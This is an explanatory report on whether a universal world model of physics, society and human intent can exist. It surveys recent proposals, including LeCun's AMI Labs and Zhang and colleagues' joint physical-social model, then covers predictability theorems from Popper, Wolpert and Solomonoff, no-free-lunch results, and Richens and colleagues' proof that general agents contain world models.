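# Can there be a universal world model of physics, society and human intent?

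## What a universal world model would be, and who proposes one

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment, given the environment's present state and an action. Engineers write some world models by hand, such as physics simulators, and train others on records of past events. Robots and game-playing programs run several candidate actions through a world model, compare the predicted results and carry out the action that looks best. Most world models so far cover a single field, such as weather, driving or the workings of a website. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed much broader models, the broadest of which would cover physical events, societies and what people think and intend. Others doubt that anyone can build such a universal world model, or that the phrase has a settled meaning. Part of the disagreement arises because "universal" can mean at least four things,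 and a proof or experiment that counts against a universal model in one sense often doesn't count against it in the others.

### What a world model computes

The core of a world model is its transition function, which AI researchers write as T(s′ | s, a). For a present state s and an action a, it gives the probability of each possible next state s′. Suppose a robot arm is next to a cup that stands ten centimetres from the edge of a table. The state is the cup's position, and the action is a push of five centimetres towards the edge. To use invented numbers, the transition function might give a probability of 0.90 that the cup ends up standing five centimetres from the edge, 0.07 that it ends up on its side, and 0.03 that the gripper slips and the cup stays where it was. To plan further ahead, the robot feeds each predicted state back in as the present state. If every move in a plan succeeds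 with probability 0.90, a plan of ten moves succeeds with a probability of only about 0.35. Errors in the model's probabilities can also build up with each prediction.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their definitions around that chain in *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that surveys more than 400 works and has not been peer reviewed. They distinguish models that predict single steps from "simulators", whose predictions must also stay usable over many steps, change in a sensible direction when the action changes, and obey the laws of the field. Models that revise themselves when their predictions keep failing rank above simulators. A weather emulator can count as a simulator under this scheme even without a planner attached.

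In their notation, the true state is hidden, so the robot has to infer where the cup is from camera images. Inferring a cup's position is a small part of the task, but inferring a person's intention may be most of it, since no sensor records an intention directly.

The cup model is a domain model, meaning a world model limited to one field. Suppose a person is sitting at the table. Half the time she intends to drink, and when she does, she has an 80% chance of taking the cup within the next second. Otherwise she leaves it alone. A model whose state includes only the cup's position will learn that the cup has a 40% chance of leaving the table in that second. This is the correct average, but the true chance on any occasion is either 80% or zero, depending on her intention. Adding her intention to the state corrects the error. In effect, researchers who propose a universal world model are asking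 how far they can widen the state in this way.

### The proposals

Yann LeCun's version has the most funding. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). LeCun thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence because real-world data is messier and harder to predict than text. AMI Labs therefore trains models that predict abstract summaries of sensor data and ignore unpredictable detail. It lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as applications. Its first partner, the health-technology company Nabla, will get first access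 to the technology, Fortune (2025) reported.

There is much less public information about the universal part of the plan. *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, a March 2026 report in The News International that draws on an interview LeCun gave to WIRED, says AMI is seeking to work with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine, robotics and other industries with plenty of data. It says AMI will "also" develop a "universal world model" as the basis of a generally intelligent system. It gives no date and does not state that the industrial work comes first, though that is the natural guess. The phrase "universal world model" does not appear in AMI's own statement of purpose. The company does not promise quick products either. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, its chief executive, Alexandre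 LeBrun, told reporters that the project "starts with fundamental research".

LeCun's universal model would probably cover less than the word "universal" suggests. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that AMI is building "generic foundation models" for any situation where an intelligent system has to "run something physical". That description covers factories, power grids and bodies, but leaves open whether the model would also cover elections or grudges. LeCun also seems unlikely to back a model of everything, since he dislikes even the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He considers human intelligence itself quite specialised, as a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* shows.

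Zhang, Ma and colleagues in Beijing (2025) commit more plainly to the wide goal. In *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, they argue that the next advance in world models depends on predicting physical and social dynamics together, including how each affects the other. Their leading example is city traffic. A model of how vehicles accelerate and brake, they write, will not predict traffic reliably if it leaves out drivers' stress and their respect for the norms of the road, since these change how the vehicles move. Physical conditions also affect social life. Scarcity of a resource can weaken the norms of cooperation around it, and a natural disaster can change the relationships within a community.

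Their formal proposal divides the state of the world into four parts: the physical environment, each agent's physical state, each agent's social state (beliefs, goals), and a relation, such as trust, for each ordered pair of agents. With n agents, that makes 1 + n + n + n(n − 1) components. A junction with 30 road users has 931, of which 900 are social. A working model would drop nearly all the relations between pairs, because most people at a junction don't interact, but someone has to decide which to drop.

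Zhang and colleagues then ask for a single transition function over the whole state, which they insist is more than a physical function and a social function placed side by side. In the cup example, multiplying a model of the cup that ignores the woman by a model of the woman that ignores the cup does not predict when the cup will leave the table. Their sign of this entanglement is positive mutual information between physical and social state, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This test is too weak, because two things can carry information about each other from a shared past and still evolve separately from now on. Even when they do affect each other, the effect may be too small to justify a joint model.

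They name four obstacles. Physical data are objective and have units, while trust and belief have none, so a model needs a way to represent both. Physical and social dynamics feed back into each other. Few datasets record both the physical and the social side of the same events. And nobody has a robust way to evaluate a combined model.

When they discuss how social rules shift, they raise a further difficulty that may be worse than any of the four. Whether a promise produces trust depends on culture, the history between two people and how sincere the promise seems, and events from long ago can influence the next step. Using a transition function means assuming that the present state contains everything relevant to what follows. If a quarrel from ten years ago still matters, either the state must include it or the transition function leaves out a cause.

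Engineers could instead keep separate models and connect them, for example by having a traffic simulator query a model of drivers. Zhang and colleagues reply that models learned in isolation miss how the domains affect one another. But their research plan also suggests "modular components" with two-way connections, so the remaining disagreement is about how much information must pass between modules. In their position paper, they argue from examples and a survey of existing systems. The traffic example is a persuasive illustration, but they do not measure how much accuracy a purely physical traffic model loses.

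In *Critiques of World Models* (2025), Eric Xing and colleagues argue that a world model should simulate all the actionable possibilities of the real world, so that an agent can reason and act with a purpose. They outline a general-purpose architecture with several levels of representation, some continuous and some discrete, as the basis of a future system that they call PAN, for "physical, agentic and nested". Limiting the model to actionable possibilities excludes whatever no agent could do anything about, but it excludes very little of human life, because people act on one another all day by persuading, hiring and threatening.

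Robert Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026) argues from safety engineering that a world model used to control an AI system must cover the social and mental worlds, down to what a user is likely to think on reading a reply. Worden starts from the claim that nobody can have a manageable theory of a large neural network, because the theory would be a list of billions of connection weights. He compares such a network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. After 120 correct answers, a tester knows that the program handles those 120 cases but has no reason to trust the next answer. Safety must therefore come from something outside the network that can veto its outputs, and several researchers have proposed a world model for that role. The model would have to predict harm, and much of the harm an AI system can do happens through people, so a model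 that forecasts only physical consequences would miss it.

He writes that theories in natural science have fairly sharp limits of validity, explain many data with few assumptions and, apart from cases such as chaotic dynamics, make predictions. Theories of society, he says, do none of this well. He calls building a world model with the required scope "a daunting research challenge". His partial solution is for the model to assign broad probabilities over many possible social theories and block more actions where uncertainty is greater.

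Under that remedy, a guard whose predictions are uncertain for nearly every human consequence will block nearly every action that affects people, and whoever deploys it will soon loosen it. Worden's argument is also in tension with itself. He distrusts neural networks because no one has a manageable theory of them, and he wants a model built with conventional software to take charge, but by his own account no one has a good theory of society to put in that software. The veto does require the scope he asks for, but his paper leaves open whether anyone can supply it.

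### Narrower uses of the term

Many people use "world model" to mean only a model of the physical world. *From language models to world models*, an article from the French data-protection authority CNIL, traces the idea to early work on abstracting "the external, physical world", and cites LeCun's ambition of an AI that understands "the real, physical world". Worden thinks this is the usual sense, and quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compares his own use of the term to a physics engine. But Marcus defines a world model as a stable, updatable representation of some entities "within some slice of the world", and a slice may contain people, so the quotation supports Worden less than he thinks. Worden's other source is a summary generated by Google's AI, which is poor evidence of what researchers mean.

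Zhang and colleagues find that researchers almost always model the physical and the social separately. Physical models treat people as simple reactive objects or give them fixed rules of behaviour. Systems that infer beliefs and desires are mostly tested on simplified tasks that involve little physics, such as the Sally-Anne task, in which the system must recognise that a character holds a false belief about where an object is.

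Chu and colleagues accept the breadth of the field and divide it by the laws that predictions must obey. Their physical regime covers contact, friction and gravity, and a physics engine can check predictions there for errors such as one object passing through another. The digital regime covers software, where predictions can be checked by running the program. In the scientific regime, people only partly understand the mechanisms, so predictions must be tested by experiment. The social regime covers beliefs, goals, norms and institutions. It differs from the others because conventions about what should happen influence what happens, and because beliefs about the state change the state, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail.

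This scheme puts mental matters in the social regime, whereas Worden lists them separately. Chu and colleagues stress that the regimes overlap. Driving involves both physical dynamics and social norms, and drug design combines natural mechanisms with digital simulation. The narrow use of the term is therefore convenient for research but does not match the jobs people want done. Even a self-driving car, a product in one domain, needs some ability to predict what a pedestrian at the kerb will do.

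### When a prediction problem has a proper answer

The complaint that the whole goal is ill-defined can be made precise using the mathematical concept of a well-posed problem. In the early twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for such a problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

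The cup example can violate each of these conditions. If a screen in front of the woman announces whether she will take the cup, and she always does the opposite, neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct, so no solution exists. If we ask who left the cup at the edge, given only where it stands, many answers are equally good. If the cup is balanced exactly on the rim, a shift too small to measure decides whether it falls.

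An ill-posed problem can still be meaningful, and adding assumptions can make it solvable. Medical scanners, for example, rely on assumptions about what a plausible image looks like. Often it is enough to ask a less demanding question. We can get a stable answer to how often cups balanced in roughly the same position fall, even though there is none for whether a particular cup will fall. A proposed universal model should therefore be judged by which question it is supposed to answer. The proposals fall into four readings on this point. This classification, and the use of Hadamard's conditions to assess it, are this report's own.

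An *exact copy* would reproduce every detail of the world and its future. Zhang and colleagues sometimes suggest this goal, as when they describe models that "truly mirror reality", but their plan emphasizes abstraction and so requires less. An exact copy faces a stability problem, because some physical systems magnify tiny differences in their starting state. It is also unclear whether such a copy could exist, since it would be part of the world it has to copy.

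A *best possible predictor* gives the most accurate probabilities that the evidence allows, for any question. For the balanced cup, it answers "about one half". Worden's guard, which spreads its belief over many theories, is similar but less ambitious. Two reasoners who see the same evidence but start from different assumptions can reach different probabilities without either making a mistake, in which case there is no single best answer until someone fixes the starting assumptions.

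Most of the money and effort goes into *one broad system*, a single trained system that makes useful predictions in every domain, though with uneven accuracy. The joint model of Zhang and colleagues fits this reading, and so does LeCun's universal model if it extends beyond physical systems. Many different systems could fit the description, which is fine if the aim is to use one of them but a problem if the aim is to learn from it what people really intend, because two systems could forecast the same behaviour and attribute it to different motives. The weak point of this reading is that the proposals seldom say how useful the predictions must be. If the threshold is low, the goal is easy to reach, and if it is high, the goal becomes close to building the best possible predictor.

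A model can also be *sufficient for stated tasks*, meaning that it is designed to be accurate enough for a listed set of goals and nothing else. Chu and colleagues lean this way when they judge a world model by the quality of the decisions it supports. Once someone writes down the tasks and the error each can tolerate, we can determine whether a model is good enough. How hard it is to build such a model depends on the tasks. "Push cups without breaking them" is narrow, but "veto every harmful output" covers so many cases that it brings back most of the difficulty of predicting society. There are theorems about whether an agent that can handle a long enough list of tasks must contain a model of the whole world.

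### The sceptical argument

Many sceptics accept that a universal model makes sense on one reading or another and doubt the order of events. They expect AI to master fields one by one, with anything universal far behind. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Fields differ in their laws, in the data they offer, and in how quickly and clearly events correct a wrong prediction.
2. A learned model becomes accurate where data are plentiful and correction is quick and clear.
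3. So accuracy in one field does not by itself carry over to another, and models improve at different speeds in different fields.
4. A universal world model has to be accurate in every field, and also about the ways in which fields affect each other.
5. So it arrives no sooner than accuracy in the slowest field.
6. A model of a single field has to wait for none of the others.
7. So domain capabilities come first, and a universal world model comes last or never.

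Premise 1 has wide support, including from some people who favour the universal goal. Chu and colleagues describe how checking a prediction about software differs from checking one in science. Zhang and colleagues complain that data covering physical and social events together are scarce, and Worden describes how far theories of society lag behind theories of nature.

The argument is most open to challenge at the step to premise 3. A network trained on many fields at once might learn structure that they share, so that data from a field with plenty of it improve predictions in a field with little. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment, and the differences in premise 1 do not settle it. Premise 6 is also doubtful, at least for fields that involve people. If Zhang and colleagues are right about traffic, building a driving model does depend on first being able to predict drivers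 to some extent.

The conclusion also depends heavily on what "universal world model" means. If it means an exact copy of everything, the conclusion is nearly trivial, because the copy includes every field. If it means one broad system, premise 4 requires more than the definition does, because the definition allows uneven accuracy. Even if premise 4 stands, "domain capabilities come first" can mean that some fields become predictable before others, or that engineers will build separate models for separate fields and only later join them. The premises support the first interpretation but give no reason to expect the second. A single system trained on everything could write excellent software and forecast elections badly, and still fit every step down to the fifth.

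## Mathematical proofs about predicting everything

Mathematicians and philosophers have long studied the two most demanding interpretations of a universal world model, the exact copy and the best possible predictor. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an early version of the exact copy in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at a single moment, and that can analyse all these data. For this intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

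Laplace was spelling out what determinism means, which is that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every later time. He did not specify whether the intellect is part of the universe. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe from prediction by some part of it, which they call embedded predictability. They accept that an outside observer with perfect knowledge could predict everything in a deterministic universe, but deny that any part of the universe, which includes any world model engineers build, could do so even with perfect measurements, unlimited memory and arbitrarily fast computing.

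### Predictors inside the world

Karl Popper argued for a limit of this kind in a two-part 1950 article, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise him, he held that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and cannot contain enough information about itself to predict its own future accurately. For example, a computer that tries to write down its complete present state changes that state by writing. The record is therefore out of date when the computer finishes it, and correcting the record changes the state again.

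Counting shows the point about information more simply. Suppose a world consists of a machine with three on-off switches and a separate lamp that is also on or off. The machine has eight possible states and the world has sixteen, so the machine cannot have a separate state for each state of the world. This argument assumes that the world is finite and that the lamp varies independently of the switches. If, by the laws of that world, the first switch determined whether the lamp was on, eight states would be enough. Some kinds of complete self-description are also possible. Programmers have written many programs that print their own complete source code, which, unlike the full state of the machine, stays the same while the program runs.

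Popper also argued from Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He suggested that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to settle whether it is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and the computer could easily predict that message. They think Popper's arguments fall short and say he seems to have admitted this.

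*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a simpler case, a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if it is fed the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it is fed the prediction that it will flash red. Any programmer could write the code for it. Rummens and Cuypers reduce the problem to a line of algebra. The predictor must print a prediction P that equals the box's action A, but the box always makes A equal to not-P. P would therefore have to equal not-P, which is impossible. A person who always does the opposite of the prediction she is shown poses the same problem.

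The box is deterministic. Suppose the predictor prints "green" whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. Then the box will flash red, and everyone can work this out beforehand, including the predictor. The predictor still cannot correctly print "red", because that would make the box flash green. More computing power doesn't help, provided that the predictor has to answer at a fixed time and the box has time to react. Keeping the forecast secret does help, so the proof limits what a predictor can correctly announce to the system it is predicting, rather than what it can know. An observer outside the universe who never communicated with the box could predict every flash, so the box doesn't support Izolda Takács's much stronger conclusion from the paradox that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense".

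Ismael also explains why a predictor inside the world could never have Laplace's starting data. An astronomer might list every body she can find, with its exact position and speed. She still couldn't deduce where the planets will be tomorrow, because Newton's equations also allow a world with all those bodies plus one more, approaching fast from far away. She would need to know that her list is complete, and she can't learn that by observation. Special relativity doesn't help, because no influence travels faster than light, so any event even slightly in the future depends partly on influences that have not yet reached her. This is a convincing argument against certainty but a weak one against ordinary forecasting, since astronomers predict eclipses very well without having ruled out undetected bodies.

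### Wolpert's theorems

David Wolpert found a more general limit that requires neither a contrary box nor an announced forecast. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from the set U of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. It defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U. For each history, the set-up function X gives the device's configuration, including the question it is asked, and the conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes (+1) or no (−1). Both depend on the history because the device is physically part of the universe. The definition includes no order in time, so it covers instruments that observe the present and records of the past as well as machines that predict the future.

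Wolpert then defines success. A device "weakly infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to the question "does it have this value?" The guarantee has to hold in every history in which the device has that set-up. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a miniature universe with only three histories. Here it is with the weather as the quantity:

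| History | Set-up | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

With set-up 1, the device correctly answers "will it be clear?", with yes in history a and no in history c. With set-up 2, it correctly answers "will it be cloudy?" with no, since the only history with that set-up has a clear sky. So the device infers the sky. This standard is generous, because the device gets credit in history b even if it printed "no" without measuring anything. A proof that inference is impossible is stronger if it holds even under such a generous standard.

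The same device always gives the wrong answer to the question "will your answer be no?" In history a it answers yes, which is wrong because it did not answer no. In histories b and c it answers no, which is wrong because it did answer no. Changing the table does not help, because some set-up would have to guarantee that Y equals −Y, and neither +1 nor −1 equals its own negative. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and it shows that for every inference device there is at least one yes-or-no quantity that it does not infer.

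Wolpert shows that this question, which looks like a trick, can be asked as a plain question about the physical world. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics determine what each possible state at eleven o'clock becomes by noon. H is the set of noon states that follow from the eleven o'clock states in which the device displays "yes". If the device is asked before eleven whether the universe will be outside H at noon, it cannot guarantee a correct answer, even if the programmer has typed the correct answer into its program.

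A second machine might be able to answer that question, and Wolpert proves that for any single quantity, some device could infer it. But even a large team of machines, with an overseer that sends each question to the right member, could not answer every question. The team and its overseer together make up one device, so the theorem applies to them too.

His theorem about pairs is more interesting for a model that has to cover people. Two devices cannot both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. Suppose Bob's set-up guarantees a correct answer to "is Alice answering yes?", and Alice's guarantees a correct answer to "is Bob answering no?" If Alice answers yes, Bob must answer yes, which makes Alice wrong. If Alice answers no, Bob must answer no, and Alice is wrong again. In any group of independent devices,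 therefore, at most one can infer all the others. The theorem doesn't apply if the set-up of one device partly controls the set-up of the other.

People are predictors too, and they sometimes predict the behaviour of machines. If a person could guarantee correct answers about a world model's output, the model could not guarantee correct answers about that person's output. But hardly anyone can guarantee correct answers about a large program, and the theorem still allows a person and a model to predict each other correctly most of the time.

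These proofs rest on different assumptions. The switch-counting argument assumes a finite world with independent parts. The contrary box requires an announced prediction, a fixed deadline and a mechanism that reacts to the announcement. Wolpert's results assume a device that is part of the universe and can give both answers, and they count only guaranteed success. His theorem about pairs also requires independent set-ups. None of the proofs depends on quantum chance or on chaos, the rapid growth of tiny errors in some physical systems. Wolpert points out that his limits would hold in a finite, classical universe, and even for computers more powerful than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. So better hardware or new physics would not remove them.

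Wolpert's basic theorems are limited because they only rule out guaranteed correctness. A machine that answered a million questions about the world correctly and got only the questions about its own answers wrong would fail his test, but it would still be extremely useful. Wolpert acknowledges that the limits often don't matter, because people usually care about particular quantities rather than all of them. His later paper also extends the theory to devices that are only probably right, with a bound on the product of two devices' error probabilities. The mathematics is much more encouraging for a model that only has to give good probabilities.

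### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that comes as close as anyone has to the best possible one. It takes a record of observations, coded as a string x of zeros and ones, and gives a probability for the next bit. It does this by considering every computer program that could have produced the record. Shorter programs count for more: a program of n bits gets weight 2^(−n), which is the chance of typing it by tossing a coin n times. The probability of a string is the sum of these weights over all programs p whose output begins with that string:

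P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

To predict the next bit, one compares P for the record followed by 0 with P for the record followed by 1, and scales the two numbers so that they add up to one. In an invented example, the record is 010101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 15-bit program prints "01" three times and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. The real sum includes infinitely many programs. It expresses Occam's razor in numbers by favoring simple explanations without discarding complicated ones.

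Solomonoff proved a remarkable theorem about how well this works. Let the true process be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including processes with real randomness in them, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates them. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability, and square it. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the bound on the expected total of these squares in terms of the weight that the predictor assigns to the true process. Written in terms of program length, the bound for binary sequences is

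total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

up to a constant that depends on technical details of the definition. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states a bound twice as large, because it adds up the errors on both symbols, 0 and 1, at every step.

For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the bound on the total expected squared error over the entire infinite future is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to this total, so the predictor can expect to be off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 34,700 steps. After enough data, its probabilities are practically the true ones. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* covers mistakes in which the predictor bets on the wrong bit. Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many of these on any sequence that a computer could generate. On random processes, even a predictor that knows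 the true probabilities keeps making mistakes. Solomonoff's makes more, but the excess grows only like the square root of the number made by the predictor that knows the true probabilities.

The theorem does not restrict when the errors occur. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for a city, let alone for the world. If that length were a billion bits, the bound would be about 347 million, and a predictor could perform badly for a very long time without exceeding it.

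No computer can run the predictor either, because calculating the sum exactly requires knowing whether each program will eventually print the record. Some programs run forever without printing anything further, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will stop. A computer can estimate the sum by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints the record. The estimates approach the right value, but the computer can never determine how close they are.

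A version of the contrary box gives another proof that the predictor is uncomputable. Suppose a computer could run the predictor. Then someone could write a program that runs it on the record so far and prints whichever next bit it gives the lower probability. Say this program is 1,000 bits long. At every step the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of at most one half, so its squared error is at least 0.25. After 1,387 steps the total is above 346.7, which exceeds Solomonoff's bound (ignoring the small constant, which would only postpone the contradiction). Since the bound holds, no such program can exist, so no computer can run the predictor.

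This also shows why the theorem assumes an environment that does not contain the predictor. The theorem covers only processes that a computer could calculate, and a world in which someone consults Solomonoff's predictor and acts on its predictions is not one of them. The bound therefore does not apply there, so a forecast that changes its own outcome is a difficulty even for the ideal predictor. Computers can run approximations of the predictor, and people can react to those. But for each approximation, the contrary program is an ordinary program, and its output is a fairly simple sequence that the approximation gets wrong forever.

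A program's length also depends on the reference machine, meaning the programming language it is written in, and Wolpert counts this choice as an arbitrary element in the usual definition of complexity. The effect is limited because an interpreter lets a program written for one machine run on another. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, a process with a 1,000-bit program on the first machine needs at most 1,500 bits on the second, and the bound in Solomonoff's theorem rises from 347 to about 520. This difference does not grow with more data, so it matters less as the record gets longer, but on a short record it can determine the forecast. There is also no limit on how long an interpreter can be, and a contrived choice of machine can make almost any theory look simple. The reference machine is therefore one of the starting assumptions needed to define a single best predictor, and Solomonoff's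 theorem does not specify it.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Another group of theorems would support sceptics of a universal model if they applied to the actual world, because they seem to show that no general-purpose learner can be any good. The best-known version for learning from examples is also Wolpert's, from 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states it, every learner's accuracy on examples it has not yet seen is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

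Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels of three photographs, each "cat" or "not cat", and has to label two more. There are four ways to label two photographs. If all four are equally likely whatever the first three labels were, then any guess gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in one case. Every learner therefore averages one correct label out of two, the same as guessing at random.

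The No Free Lunch theorem is a poor argument for the sceptics' conclusion about world models. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorem to argue for something close to that conclusion, namely that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should work on specific domains instead. But the theorem treats all labellings as equally likely, as the paper explains. Under that assumption, the examples a learner has seen contain no information about the ones it hasn't seen, so even a specialist can't learn anything from experience. A model trained only on weather would forecast the weather no better than chance, or than a model trained on everything.

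The actual world has regular patterns, such as seasons, grammar and most people sleeping at night, so it does not look like a random draw from all possible worlds. A random draw would almost always produce a world without usable patterns, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the learning problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks have built-in biases that suit it. A bias toward simple patterns is enough for learning wherever the data are simple.

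Given that reply, the theorem can't be used as a proof against general learners. But the reply doesn't prove that one learner will do well on everything, since a network's inductive biases might work well for images but poorly for human motives.

### What can still be approximated

The proofs rule out a complete copy of the world that includes itself and never makes a mistake about the world. No advance in engineering will make a universal model in that sense possible. The self-reference proofs don't apply to a copy of everything except itself, at least as long as nothing in the rest of the world responds to its predictions. But such a copy would still need a complete list of the world's contents, which Ismael's astronomer could never finish.

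Engineers can approximate the ideal predictor by replacing "all programs" with a list of models that their computers can run, giving each a starting weight and shifting weight towards the ones that predict well. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves that error bounds of Solomonoff's kind also hold for such restricted lists, and calls the resulting predictor an "excellent substitute" for one that knows the true probabilities. With a million candidate models of equal starting weight, one of which is true, the total expected squared error on a binary sequence is at most half the natural logarithm of a million, or only about 7. It is hard to make sure that the list includes a true model. Physicists can often write a list that contains something very near the truth, but nobody knows how to write one for a quarrel between two neighbours.

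## Theorems on how much of the world a capable agent must model

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A machine could therefore behave intelligently without an internal model, by reacting from moment to moment to what it senses. Many later agents have been "model-free", meaning that their training rewards them for acting well but never requires them to predict what happens next. If such agents could become competent at every task, it would matter much less that nobody knows how to build a model that predicts everything.

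Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ruled out much of this route in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that each take many steps, its behaviour contains an accurate transition function, however it was trained. An observer could work out the transition probabilities just by setting the agent goals and watching what it does.

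### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition function never changes, the agent sees the complete state at every step, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

Richens and colleagues build goals out of sub-goals. A sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, on the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a fixed series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

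The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best any agent could do, so unavoidable bad luck doesn't count against it. If the best possible robot would deal with the machine 60% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to do so at least 54% of the time. The theorem requires this standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them. For simplicity, it also assumes that the agent always does the same thing given the same history and goal. It assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or whether its preferences are rational.

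### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot pushes a cup, and an observer wants to know the probability P that the cup stays upright. The observer tells the robot to press either a blue or a red button, then push the cup 50 times, putting it back in place after each push. The robot succeeds if it pressed blue and the cup stays upright at most 20 times, or if it pressed red and the cup stays upright more than 20 times. Its choice of button is therefore a bet on whether the cup will stay upright more than 20 times.

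The observer then repeats the question with other thresholds. A competent robot bets on "more" when the threshold is low and on "at most" when it is high. It changes its bet near the median number of successes, so dividing the threshold where it switches by 50 gives an estimate of P.

If P is 0.5 and the threshold is 24, "more than 24" comes true with a probability of 0.556 and "at most 24" with a probability of 0.444. A robot that bet on "at most 24" would succeed 20% less often than the best possible robot, which is more than a failure rate of 0.1 allows. At a threshold of 25 the two probabilities swap, so the robot has to switch its bet to "at most 25". The observer divides 25 by 50 and gets 0.5, the exact value of P.

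Theorem 1 limits the error for every value of P, every failure rate below 1 and every depth above 1:

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push uses two sub-goals, one for getting into position and pushing and one for the outcome. The button adds one more, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The error in the example was zero. The formula is looser because it uses an inequality that has to hold for all combinations of values.

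Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same error bound of 0.075 if it keeps to that rate on goals up to depth 901. But the bound is loose for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard and still treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible, which is a serious problem if the model is meant to prevent accidents.

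The theorem also gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only immediate goals. In their Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't derive any informative bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is optimal. Suppose one button lights a lamp with a probability of 0.9 and another lights it with a probability of 0.2. An agent that only ever has to light the lamp on the next step needs to know only which button is better, so it would behave the same way if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2. The need to weigh up long sequences of steps is what forces an agent to acquire a world model.

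Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The recovered transition function still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

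The older "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) is often cited for the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues object that it establishes only that a good regulator follows a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state. Their own theorem is much stronger, but it proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A transition function also leaves some causal questions open. If a thermostat's display and the temperature of a room always change in the same step, the transition function gives the probability of each pair of readings but doesn't determine which one causes the other to change. An agent can achieve its goals in that room without knowing this, unless someone breaks the thermostat.

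### The world that the theorem takes for granted

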